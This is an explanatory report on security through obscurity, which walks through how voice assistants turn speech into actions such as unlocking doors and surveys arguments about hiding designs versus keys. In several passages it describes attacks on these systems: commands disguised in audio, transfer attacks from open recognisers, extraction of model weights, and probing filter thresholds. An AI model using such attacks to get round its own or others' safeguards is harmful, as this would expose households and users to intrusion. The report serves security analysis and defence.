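# Security through obscurity in voice assistants and other AI systems

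## How a voice assistant works and what security through obscurity means

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting a system by hiding its design, its internals or the inputs it accepts. The phrase comes from computer security, where people mostly use it as a criticism, but the practice is common. A company that builds an AI system may keep the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) on its own servers, withhold the model's instructions, or leave an input channel out of the manual. Often the motive is commercial and any protection is a by-product. But sometimes the company presents the secrecy as a reason to believe the system is safe, and a buyer, a regulator or one of the company's own engineers has to decide whether it is a good reason.

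Voice assistants are a useful case because a spoken command passes through several components. The makers have documented some of these in detail, including the equations, and keep others as trade secrets. A command can also have physical effects, such as unlocking a door.

### From the microphone to the lock

Apple, Amazon and academic researchers have each described parts of how a voice assistant handles a command such as "Alexa, unlock the front door."

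The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, 16,000 a second in the "Hey Siri" system that Apple described in 2017. Software then cleans and condenses the stream, usually in the order given in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020). An algorithm picks out the stretches that contain speech, a filter removes the high frequencies, and the software cuts what remains into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. The software then uses a fixed formula to calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency, weight the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, and reduce the result to a short list of numbers, called "features". Most systems use the same published formula, but the maker can keep its own settings private, such as the exact filter and the method of noise reduction.

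At this stage, an outsider needs no account, password or network connection, only a way of making a sound. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, points out that locks control physical access and firewalls control network access, but access by sound is much harder to control. She cites advice to keep Amazon Echo speakers that run a smart home away from doors and windows. She also cites a case in which someone opened a house door by shouting a command to Siri from outside. This required no knowledge of how Siri worked.

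Next comes the wake-word detector, a small model that runs all the time and reacts to one phrase. In Apple's 2017 design a neural network took in about a fifth of a second of audio at a time and gave a probability to each of roughly 20 classes of sound: the parts of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. The detector then had to decide whether the right sounds had come in the right order, and for this it kept a running score:

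F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's score for the i-th sound of the phrase at moment t, s is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m is a penalty for moving on to the next. F is the highest total across all ways of lining up the audio so far with the phrase. If the total for the last sound passed a threshold, the phone woke. If the total fell just short, the phone became more sensitive for a few seconds in case the owner tried again. On iPhones, a small network (five layers of 32 units) did the first check on a low-power chip, and a larger one (five layers of 192) repeated it on the main processor. Apple's servers then checked again and sent the phone back to sleep if the phrase was something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

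Apple thus published the detector's structure, layer sizes and scoring rule, but not the trained weights or thresholds. In a later article, from the iOS 17 period, Apple described a system that runs entirely on recent devices and adds models that use the whole utterance to assess whether the person was addressing Siri. According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the device first detects the wake word, and the cloud then rejects similar-sounding words such as "Alex" and "election".

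These checks are meant more for convenience than for security. Apple's detector compares the speaker's voice with phrases the owner recorded at set-up, and Apple explained in 2017 that it did this because false triggers are annoying. *Homebot* (2026), a design for a home assistant, makes speaker verification optional and uses it as a hint about which family member is talking. A check tuned to prevent accidents may do little to stop someone who is trying to get past it.

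Wake words such as "Alexa" are public knowledge. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Krzywicki and Wodnicki, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed phrase with a small model that uses the current utterance and the surrounding conversation to decide whether to activate the assistant. Outsiders would then no longer know exactly which sentences wake the device, and a maker might be tempted to treat their ignorance as protection.

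Once the device is awake, the speech recogniser (also called ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns the rest of the sound into text. For each frame, a neural network gives a probability to every possible character. The frame-by-frame output for "lock" might be "llo-ockk", so a decoder searches for the most likely real word. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, the result is LOCK at 90%, LOOK at 7% and LOKK at 3%. Some systems return all the percentages and others only the top word. An attacker who is altering a recording little by little can use the percentages to tell whether the last change helped, which the top word alone usually doesn't show. Abdullah and colleagues call the construction of Alexa's and Siri's recognisers a closely guarded trade secret. Other recognisers, such as Kaldi, are open, so anyone can download them and study every part.

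The text then goes to a language model, which interprets the request and identifies the device or service that can carry it out. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in 2025, it said that a routing system matches each request to a suitable model from a set that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, and that the models can call several services in a row. Amazon's Daniel Rausch put the number of models behind Alexa at over 70, according to the Association for Advancing Automation. So the names of some models are public, and users can see what the assistant answers and does. The launch statement does not include the router's rules or the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see.

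The last part of the chain is the tool that moves the bolt, and its design is almost entirely public. Amazon's developer documentation describes the Lock and Unlock commands, the three states a lock can report (locked, unlocked, jammed), and what the lock must send back if it needs more than five seconds. Reading this documentation is not enough to open someone's door. Unlocking is off until the owner enables it in the app. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* (2025) explains that every request to the lock maker's servers also carries an access token for that customer's account.

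The owner also needs a secret. Schlage's *What you need to know to use Amazon Alexa*, a lock maker's guide for customers, says that anyone who enables voice unlocking must choose a four-digit PIN, which Alexa asks for before unlocking the door. Three wrong attempts turn the feature off, so someone guessing at random has about 3 chances in 10,000 of getting in, provided the owner did not choose an obvious PIN such as 1234. A guest may overhear the owner saying the PIN, but the owner can change it in the app within minutes, and knowing it does not help the guest unlock any other house.

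### Models that take in sound directly

Newer assistants can skip the separate transcription step by using an audio-language model, which takes in the sound itself. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of building one. An adaptor can pass the numerical output of an audio encoder straight into the language model, or the system can split the sound into discrete units that the model processes in sequence, much as it processes pieces of text.

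The loss of the transcript is probably the biggest change for security. In the older chain, a maker can put a filter between the recogniser and the language model that checks text such as "unlock the front door" before anything acts on it. With direct audio, there is no transcript to check unless the maker adds a step to produce one.

The range of sounds that can trigger an action also grows. *DESAMO* (2025), a smart-home device for older adults, responds not only to speech but also to falls and screams, which a speech recogniser would have discarded. Its model runs entirely on the device, in the customer's home rather than on the maker's servers. Some compact audio models, including Gemma 3n, are openly released, so a product that uses one unchanged has no secret model.

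For both the kitchen speaker with a recogniser and DESAMO, understanding a command is separate from being entitled to obey it. Wang and colleagues stress that successfully perceiving an instruction does not establish whether the speaker had the authority to give it.

### Keys, design secrets and attackers

The PIN and the recogniser's weights are both secrets, but the consequences of a leak are very different for each. The table defines terms for this difference and for the relevant kinds of attacker and attack.

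| Term | Meaning | Voice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | All the points at which an outsider can send input to a system or learn something from it | The microphone, the phone app, the web pages the assistant visits and its spoken replies all belong to it. |
| Key | A secret that is hard to guess, cheap to replace and separate for each user or device | A household chooses its own spoken PIN and can change it in the app. |
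| Design secret | A fact about how a system works, shared by every copy and costly to change once known | If a recogniser's weights leak, the maker has to train and ship a new model to every affected speaker. |
| White-box access | Seeing a model's internals | A researcher downloads Kaldi and inspects its weights. |
| Black-box access | Only sending inputs and reading outputs | A visitor plays recordings to an Echo and notes how it responds. |
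| Transfer attack | An attack prepared on one model and used on another whose internals are unknown | Someone alters a song until a downloaded recogniser transcribes it as a command, then plays it to a commercial speaker. |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed against the particular defence in place | Knowing that the assistant ignores unfamiliar voices, a burglar plays an imitation of the owner's. |
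| Informed attacker | An attacker who knows everything about the system except its keys | A former engineer has the weights, thresholds and system prompt but not the household's PIN. |

Anyone with unlimited tries could easily guess a four-digit PIN, so the PIN counts as a key only because of the three-attempt limit. If a manufacturer builds the same password into every speaker it sells, that password is a design secret rather than a key, because anyone who extracts it from one speaker has it for all of them. A shared secret can affect many devices. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, counts over 600 million Alexa devices, though they do not all run the same software.

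"Black-box" also has a narrower sense in the research literature. Abdullah and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the system's task (transcribing English, say) but nothing about its other parts. They use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, and "no-box" for an attacker in the position of a caller who knows only that someone is transcribing the calls. A claim that a system withstood "black-box attacks" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many recordings the attackers could try and whether they got back percentages or just the transcript.

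### Two claims in one phrase

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines security by obscurity as trying to "maintain or increase" a system's security by keeping the design or construction of a security mechanism secret. Maintaining security this way can mean that the system is safe because outsiders do not know how it works, while increasing it can mean merely that secrecy makes a system with other defences somewhat harder to attack. In arguments about security through obscurity, people often defend the weaker claim against critics of the stronger one.

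The research organisation MITRE runs a catalogue of software-security weaknesses that distinguishes using obscurity from relying on it. Its entry *CWE-656* lists reliance on obscurity as a weakness, and defines it as a protection mechanism that depends so heavily on being obscure that knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it. The entry accepts that obscurity can be "one small part of defense in depth", since it makes more work for an attacker, but warns of significant risk when it is the primary means of protection. The rest of this report uses "relying on obscurity" in this narrow sense, to mean that no adequate protection remains once the secret is out, so a company can hide a great deal without relying on obscurity.

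Suppose two companies make voice assistants that open doors, and both keep their recogniser secret. The first requires no PIN and tells customers that nobody outside the company knows how the recogniser works. That may be true, and the secrecy may well hinder someone trying to hide a command inside a song, but it doesn't stop a person from standing at the window and saying the ordinary words. The second company keeps the same recogniser secret but also requires a PIN. If both designs were published in full, the second company's customers would still be protected by the PIN, which is a concealed key of the kind Shirey contrasts with a secret algorithm. This is the idea behind Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system's security should rest on its key and not on the secrecy of its design.

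The second maker's secrecy might still be worth something. An attacker might need a month of experiments to disguise a command well enough that the owner does not notice it, or only an afternoon. Nobody can tell which just from knowing that the recogniser is secret. An assessment of any hidden model, prompt, filter or input channel therefore has to establish how much protection remains once outsiders know the secret, and how much the secrecy adds until then.

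## The rule against relying on secrecy and its limits

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, stated the rule in 1883, in a two-part article on military ciphers. Armies were sending many more messages because of the telegraph, and officers in the field needed ciphers that worked without a large secret codebook, which the enemy might capture. Kerckhoffs gave six requirements. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. An army can tolerate losing the design only because it can quickly change the key.

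The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system" in a 1949 paper. He thought the assumption was pessimistic but realistic, since an opponent would eventually find out how the system worked. The paper dealt only with ciphers and set aside methods that conceal the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, so his maxim was not a judgement on camouflage. Part of the later disagreement comes from people applying it to camouflage.

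Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of "open design", which Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*, is that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. They expected this to let reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering it, and to let a sceptical user check that the system was good enough before trusting it. NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar advice in its *Guide to General Server Security* (SP 800-123, 2008): "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components."

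### What goes wrong with a secret design

A speaker that opens doors might be safe only as long as outsiders lack its recogniser's weights. Unlike a family's PIN, the weights are the same in every house, and more people could leak them as the product grows. At first these are engineers and contractors, but if the model runs on the device, they include every customer. According to a former official of a US National Security Agency centre, whose remark the security researcher Steven Bellovin passed on, the standard assumption there was that the Kremlin received serial number 1 of any new device.

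A single leak can help every attacker. The first attacker may need months to extract a model's weights, but can then send the file to others in minutes. The first attacker may instead keep quiet. Eugene Spafford, who helped popularise the phrase "no security through obscurity" around 1990, points out in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* that someone who discovers a secret algorithm and tells nobody can exploit it for some time before anyone fixes it.

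Replacing a design is also slow, since a new model has to reach every speaker, including those whose owners never install updates. Spafford uses the security writer Bruce Schneier's word "brittle" for such systems, which have little or no protection left once the design is discovered.

There is a technical reason why designs are harder to hide than keys. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks why this should be so when a computer stores both as strings of bits. His answer is that encrypted data only has to be unreadable, whereas a disguised program has to be unreadable and still run. Theorists proved in 2001 that some programs cannot do their job without giving away their original code. Pavlovic's practical example is the DVD. The film is encrypted, but the disc has to carry the key or no player could show it, so the protection depends on where the designers hid the key.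 That makes the hiding place a design secret. (The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could also find the key by brute force, within 18 seconds.)

When software engineers argue against relying on secrecy, they usually stress most that it keeps out the people who would have found the flaws. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson gives an example in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Banks use special cryptographic processors to protect the PINs of cash machines. These had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had given their design any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The two decades without a known attack probably reflected how few people had looked for one.

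Finally, as the computer scientist Ed Felten noted in a comment on Spafford's article, nobody can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess which algorithm a system uses, whereas the odds of guessing a random key are easy to calculate. The maker of a secret recogniser therefore cannot give buyers a figure like the 3 in 10,000 odds of guessing a PIN.

### Hiding as an added layer

All of these objections concern a system that has little else to protect it. In *Secrecy (Obscurity) is a Valid Security Layer*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2009) accepts that obscurity is a bad replacement for security, and gives the example of an expensive lock that opens if one jiggles the handle. But he defends obscurity as an addition to other protections, comparing it to painting a well-armoured tank the colour of the desert, which leaves the armour just as strong and means fewer shells hit the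 tank.

Miessler's computing example is SSH, a program for logging in to a distant machine. An SSH server normally listens on port 22, one of some 65,000 numbered channels on which a computer can accept connections. Miessler made his own server listen on port 24 as well, and over one weekend he counted more than 18,000 connections to port 22 and five to port 24. He argues that if someone released an attack on a newly discovered flaw in SSH, a server on the less usual port would be safer.

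In Errata Security's *Cliché* (2016), Robert Graham, who wrote a tool for scanning the whole internet, makes two objections to hiding a server on an unusual port. First, things are less obscure than their owners think, and public databases of internet scans may already list the server and its port. Second, hiding often hurts defenders more than attackers. When news of a flaw in SSH breaks, administrators rush to scan their networks for servers on port 22 and patch what they find. They miss the server on port 7837, which attackers may already know about.

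Graham also discusses port knocking, in which a server ignores all connections until someone contacts a particular sequence of ports. Miessler counts this as a useful layer of obscurity. Graham agrees that it is useful but considers it ordinary security, because it should still work when everyone knows the method and only the sequence is secret. In this report's terms, the sequence is meant to be a key. Graham adds that friendly readers cannot point out mistakes in secret code, and he describes a plausible mistake that a small change would fix.

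Miessler (2016), in *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, replied the next day with a formula:

risk = probability × impact

Anything that makes a successful attack less likely lowers the risk, whatever it is called. As for the forgotten server, administrators patch the program, not the port, and a company that has to scan its own network to learn what it runs has a problem regardless of which ports it uses. He also thought someone attacking millions of machines at once was unlikely to look up all the unusual ports first.

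Much of this dispute is about a word, as Miessler himself conceded. Graham agreed that moving the port is useful because it cuts out the constant automated password guessing and makes the remaining attempts worth a look. *No, Moving Your SSH Port Isn't Security by Obscurity* uses the phrase more narrowly, for hiding the mechanism itself, and treats the moved port as a layer like camouflage. But Graham's point about friends is about more than words. Miessler's formula gives a benefit only if hiding leaves everything else unchanged, which depends on the organisation. A speaker company whose own security team has never heard of a factory test command in the microphone software has the problem Graham describes.

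The tank also supports Miessler's argument better than a smart speaker would. An attacker can buy the same speaker and practise on it for a month under the same conditions, which an enemy gunner cannot do with the tank.

Jonathan Wilkins, a security officer with a long career at software companies, goes further than Miessler in the title of *Obscurity is the only security* but is more cautious about the numbers. He estimates that if one server in forty moves to a random port, scanning the entire internet takes only slightly more work. This looks like a mistake, because by his own figures, sending about 30,000 extra packets to each of some 70 million machines takes two trillion packets, compared with fewer than three billion for a scan of port 22 alone. At the speed he assumes, a ten-minute scan would take several days. He is right, though, that 30,000 packets per server is a trivial number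 for an attacker who has chosen one company. Moving the port therefore works against attackers who would accept any victim, but hardly at all against someone targeting a particular company.

Wilkins sees more promise in hidden alarms. He compares them to the "nightingale floors" of old Japanese temples and palaces, which creaked under an intruder. A modern version could send an alert whenever anyone runs a common command that staff know never to use on that machine. The intruder will avoid the command next time, but the defenders will already be watching. Spafford makes the related point that an attacker who has to probe a system to learn how it works is easier to notice.

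NIST's guide to cyber-resilient systems, SP 800-160 Volume 2 (revised in 2021), also includes deception and unpredictability among its 14 techniques for keeping systems working when attackers may already be inside. Deception includes hiding or disguising important assets, planting false information and setting up decoys. Unpredictability means changing things at random, such as by asking users to log in again at irregular times. The aim is to confuse and delay attackers and make them reveal themselves. This is consistent with the advice in SP 800-123, since a server can have decoys without depending on them. A defence that changes at random also avoids one weakness of a fixed design secret, because what an attacker has learned may no longer be true.

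### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, an American law professor, wanted to know why computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". His 2004 article, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts by asking how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

Swire distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure helps defenders and attackers. Disclosure that mainly helps defenders falls under the open-source paradigm, and disclosure that mainly helps attackers falls under the military paradigm. If disclosure helps both a great deal, the problem is one of information sharing. If it does little for either, the information can be treated as public domain. A voice assistant has examples of all four. The wake word "Alexa" belongs in the public domain, and a family's PIN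 falls under the military paradigm. The method a voice-controlled lock uses to check access tokens probably benefits from open review. News of an unfixed flaw in the lock is an information-sharing problem, because it would help burglars but also owners, who could turn off voice unlocking.

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the commercial motive for secrecy separately in a later article. A maker may keep its recogniser secret for commercial reasons, so its decision to do so is no evidence that the secrecy protects customers.

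Swire explains why soldiers and programmers reach different answers by looking at what happens after the first attack. A hidden defence can work very well once. Its later value depends on how many more attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence in time. He ranks these factors only as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical". The table applies them to a burglar alarm and a recogniser.

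| Swire's question | A hidden alarm sensor, met once by one burglar | A secret recogniser in millions of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| How well does hiding work at the first attack? | Very well, since the burglar does not know where to step. | It may spoil a disguised command, but it does nothing against an ordinary spoken one. |
| How many attacks follow? | Probably none, if the police come. | Attackers can make thousands of attempts on a speaker they own. |
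| How much do attackers learn? | The burglar learns where the sensor is, too late. | Each response shows whether a recording worked. |
| Do they tell others? | Perhaps, but the news concerns one house. | They can publish a working recording for anyone to replay. |
| Can the defender change it in time? | The owner can move the sensor in an afternoon. | The maker can replace a model on its own servers fairly quickly, but one inside the speakers only slowly. |

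Secrecy works well for the cases in the middle column and badly for those in the right-hand column. Swire gives firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms as cases where attackers can easily try again and again. But if the recogniser runs on the maker's servers, the company can limit the number of attempts from one account and look for suspicious series of near-identical recordings, which would make the secret last longer. The company can't limit attempts on a copy that runs offline.

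On a public mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to the claim in Swire's draft that there is no necessary difference between physical and computer security. He argued that people can tell whether someone stole their chair today, but not whether someone broke into their computer. This difference matters most for the last row of the table. The homeowner hears the alarm and moves the sensor, whereas a speaker company may not know that its recogniser needs changing. The ability to change a defence is therefore of little use without some way of noticing the attack, though Aitel's point does not refute the five questions.

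### Who finds the flaws first

Swire assumes a hidden feature in his questions, while Anderson considers flaws that nobody has found yet. Anderson asks whether opening a system's code helps attackers or defenders more, and concludes that under ideal conditions it helps them equally.

He starts from a standard model of software testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so the longer they go on, the rarer the remaining failures become. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers then work λ times more slowly. But if the friendly testers could not see the code either, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel:

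(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

With λ = 5, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the testers of the closed system have done the equivalent of 2,000 hours' work. An attacker who could see the code would need about 2,000 hours to find a bug, but one who cannot see it needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as for the open system.

The result holds only if there are many bugs, they are independent and statistically alike, testers find them at random, and someone fixes each one at once. Anderson did not think real systems were like this. He compared his theorem to a result in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue, and saw it as useful for directing attention to the conditions that fail. In the cash-machine case the bugs were related, so the first attack led to many others. Firms also delay repairs. Anderson recalled one vendor that spent its entire notice period arguing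 about which department was to blame.

In one of his examples, attackers have the advantage whether or not the code is open. The system has a million bugs, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found that same bug.

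Two of the conditions look especially doubtful for a voice assistant. Anderson expected outside testers without access to the code to do most of the testing, since a large product may have tens of thousands of them. But few speaker owners look for disguised commands. If the maker's own staff, who can see everything, do most of the security testing, the factors no longer cancel and secrecy gives the maker a real advantage, at least until a leak. However, engineers can seldom correct a weakness in a neural network by changing one line of code, and finding it faster is less useful to the defender if the repair takes months.

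Anderson's testers and attackers search the same system whatever happens. In a more recent model they can choose where to look. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, suppose that some searchers report flaws and others exploit them. Both kinds are equally skilled, but exploiting pays better. Examining an open system costs nothing and examining a closed one costs k. In the simplest version there are two searchers and two systems, and a searcher who values a find at V chooses the closed system if

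V × (p_closed − p_open) > k

where p is the chance of being first to find a flaw there. Suppose k is 1 and a find is worth 10 to an attacker and 2 to an honest researcher. The attacker will go to the closed system if doing so improves the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The researcher needs an improvement of more than 50. Between those values the attacker examines the closed system and the researcher the open one. A flaw in a closed system is therefore more likely to fall to an attacker first.

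Park and Park prove that this also holds with many searchers and many systems, under some further conditions, such as that very large rewards are more common among attackers. The result fails if k is so high that nobody examines the closed system. The proof may also fail if everyone has to pay even a little to examine the open ones, although Park and Park expect the conclusion to hold for realistic numbers. The theorem is about incentives and uses no data on real products, but it gives precise form to a belief that security experts had mostly justified by experience. Park and Park note that AI companies now use similar arguments to justify keeping models secret, which Hall, Mundahl and Park discussed in an earlier paper on transparent AI.

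Their broad definition of openness covers published documentation, payments for reported flaws, and promises not to sue honest researchers. A smart speaker company could therefore keep its model weights secret and still remove part of the disadvantage by making it safer and more worthwhile for honest researchers to look for flaws.

### Pavlovic's game

Pavlovic is more sympathetic to secrecy than Anderson or Park and Park. He draws on game theory, where players in a game of imperfect information, such as poker between people who know each other's habits, hide only their cards. In a game of incomplete information, they do not know each other's habits either. The cards stand for keys and the habits for a system's design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders should plan for the first kind of game. Pavlovic thinks real security is the second kind, and that defenders can improve their odds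 by studying the attacker's methods and obscuring their own.

He illustrates this with two players of equal strength who push against each other's borders. A defender who only guards a compact round territory loses, because the attacker surrounds it, sees where the defence is thin and pushes there. A defender who gives up a little ground as bait can watch the attacker come in and learn where the next push will come. This defender wins in the long run if the territory was large enough at the start.

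Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and it assumes that the attacker takes every bait. The defender's advantage comes mainly from observing the attacker, so the model supports Wilkins's alarms and NIST's decoys much better than it supports keeping a recogniser secret while learning nothing about who is attacking it.

Pavlovic also suggests that some attacks may be easy to carry out but very hard to invent, even for someone who knows the whole design. A system could then be safe until someone thought of the attack. He left this idea as a research programme. Relying on it has probably become riskier since 2011, because AI tools now find flaws on a scale that, according to Park and Park, human developers are struggling to keep up with.

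### What both sides accept

Miessler and Graham both accept that the system has to remain protected when the attacker knows the secret. Miessler's server on the unusual port was also patched, and it accepted only users with a certificate from his organisation. Spafford thinks that obscurity often works, but he says vendors should not use it as their primary protection. The speaker that opens doors therefore needs a PIN or something stronger, along with a test of what an attacker who knows the secret could still do.

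They also agree that defenders need to know what is hidden. Wilkins would give auditors all the details so that they spend their time looking for new weaknesses, not getting through layers meant to slow down an intruder. Miessler expects a company to have a list of its servers and their ports. Graham doubts that companies are so well organised, and this is most of what he and Miessler still disagree about once they have settled what "obscurity" means.

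Miessler also says that hiding improves security if it has not weakened the system in some other way, but that the effort might be better spent elsewhere. For example, replacing a server's passwords with cryptographic keys is likely to improve its security more than moving its port. None of these writers expects a secret to last forever against a determined opponent. Spafford, though sympathetic to obscurity, says that owners who try to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely will generally fail.

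## Listing the secrets and separating keys from designs

A company that wants to know how far it depends on secrecy must first list what it keeps secret. The list can be hard to compile because some of the secrets are unintentional. An engineer may have left a test command out of the manual, or the server may return transcripts without confidence percentages because the app didn't need them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, gives a checklist of what attackers might know or be able to do. It covers the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness in the running system, and whether outsiders can send queries and what they get back. The paper recommends assuming that attackers know at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in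 *Wild Patterns* that an attacker who knows what a model is for knows roughly what its maker trained it on. A maker of English-language smart speakers should therefore list the exact training recordings as a secret, since anyone can work out that they contain English speech.

For each item on the list, a reviewer can ask five questions:

1. From whom does the company hide it?
2. How hard is it to guess, or to work out from what the system does?
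3. Does each device or user have a different one?
4. How fast can someone replace it?
5. Would anyone notice that it had leaked?

The answers show whether a secret is a key or a design secret. One question covers both guessing a secret and working it out, because a secret can have too many possible values to guess and still leak the first time it is used. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that adds the same secret list of numbers to every output. An attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to get the secret. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by sending queries.

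The table gives rough answers for an imaginary speaker that opens doors and sends its audio to the maker's servers. The household PIN is there for comparison.

| Secret | Hidden from | Hard to guess or work out? | Separate for each device? | Time to replace | Would anyone notice its loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household PIN | Everyone outside the household | Yes, with a three-attempt limit | Yes | Minutes | Perhaps, if the owner checks when the door opened |
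| Secret wake phrase | Visitors and neighbours | Yes, until someone hears it | Yes | Minutes, if the owner can change it | Probably not |
| Undocumented input channel | Customers and outside researchers | It varies, and a tester may find it by accident | No | Weeks for software, years for hardware | Only if the maker logs its use |
| Model weights | Everyone outside the company | Impossible to guess, but queries reveal something about them | No | Months | Perhaps not, since a thief leaves the original in place |
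| Confidence scores | Users | Attackers can partly do without them | No | The maker can stop sending them at once, but cannot recall old ones | Yes, if someone checks what the servers return |
| Filter thresholds | Users | No, trial and error reveals them | No | Hours | Only if someone looks for series of near misses |
| System prompt | Users | Partly, since the assistant's behaviour gives clues | No | Hours | Only if someone publishes it |
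| Source code | Everyone except staff and contractors | Hard to guess, though behaviour gives clues | No | Years for a full rewrite | Perhaps not |
| Existence of a defence | Attackers | No, if it visibly refuses requests | No | The maker would need a different defence | Rarely |

Only the PIN and the wake phrase differ from house to house. The other entries are the same in every speaker, so even a company that can change its system prompt in an hour has to change it for everyone.

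Confidence scores are an odd case because the maker is withholding an output. According to *QUEEN* (2024), a defence against model copying, some users need the full scores for tasks such as recognising inputs unlike the training data. Withholding them makes copying harder. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo found that one step in reconstructing weights from the top answer alone can become exponentially harder in deeper networks, though they also proposed a partial workaround. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) recounts several earlier attacks of this kind that worked without scores.

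The filter setting that is hardest to get past can also leave the defender least able to recover once an attacker succeeds. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simple model of a filter that can check ten yes-or-no features of a request. A random request has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing if all ten features must look legitimate, and a 1 in 2 chance if the filter checks only one. But a request that passes the strict filter matches a legitimate one on all ten features, so the defender can't tell them apart. An attacker who passes the lax filter still knows nothing about the other nine features, which the defender can use to detect the attack and retrain the filter. Sethi and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the importance of some features. This makes sense for a spam filter, where a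 few extra messages do little harm, but much less sense for a door, where a single intruder can do serious harm.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) better separates what must stay secret from what attackers may know. Its method trains a model to respond in a particular way to secret trigger inputs, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. The analysis assumes that thieves know about the method but not the trigger or the settings, and accepts that thieves who learn these can remove the watermark. Wilkins's hidden alarms are an exception and can depend on their existence being secret, since they only need to surprise an intruder once.

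### A secret wake phrase

Suppose the speaker's software gives each household a secret wake phrase of two words, picked at random from a list of 10,000. The number of possible phrases is

10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8

or about 26.6 bits, since log₂(10^8) ≈ 26.6. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, and a four-digit PIN has 13.3. Someone shouting a new guess through the letterbox every five seconds, day and night, would need about eight years on average to find the phrase.

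That is probably too optimistic, because a wake-word detector also reacts to phrases that sound similar. If it accepted 100 phrases for every correct one, the average search would take about a month. Owners who choose their own words will make guessing even easier, for instance by using the dog's name. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require systems to compare each new password with a list of common, expected or compromised ones, and a speaker could do the same with new wake words.

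NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* describes a cryptographic key as never chosen by the user and typically having at least 112 bits. A wake phrase would need nine random words from the same list to reach that, and few people would want to say that many before a request.

Even a nine-word phrase would not help once someone had heard it. The owner says it aloud many times a day, perhaps near guests or an open window, and anyone who records it once can play it back. The owner could change the phrase in minutes but would have no reason to, because eavesdropping leaves no trace. The phrase therefore works as a key against strangers who have never been near the house, but hardly at all against a guest who has heard it.

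Telephone banks that recognise customers by voice have a similar problem. If the customer says the same passphrase on every call, a thief can use a recording of one call to get through the next. The bank's computer can instead choose a random phrase after the call begins and ask the customer to repeat it, which makes a recording of an earlier call almost useless. The random phrase only has to stay unknown until the bank asks for it, and nobody has to remember or replace it.

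How well this works depends on the vocabulary. If the bank asks for a string of digits, a thief who has recorded the customer saying each of the ten digits can assemble any string. If the bank asks for two words from a list of 10,000, a thief with recordings of 1,000 of them will have both words only 1% of the time. The customer's voice still protects the account because it is different for each person, but it is impossible to replace, and voice cloning can produce speech in that voice with words the customer never said.

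### Whether model weights are a key

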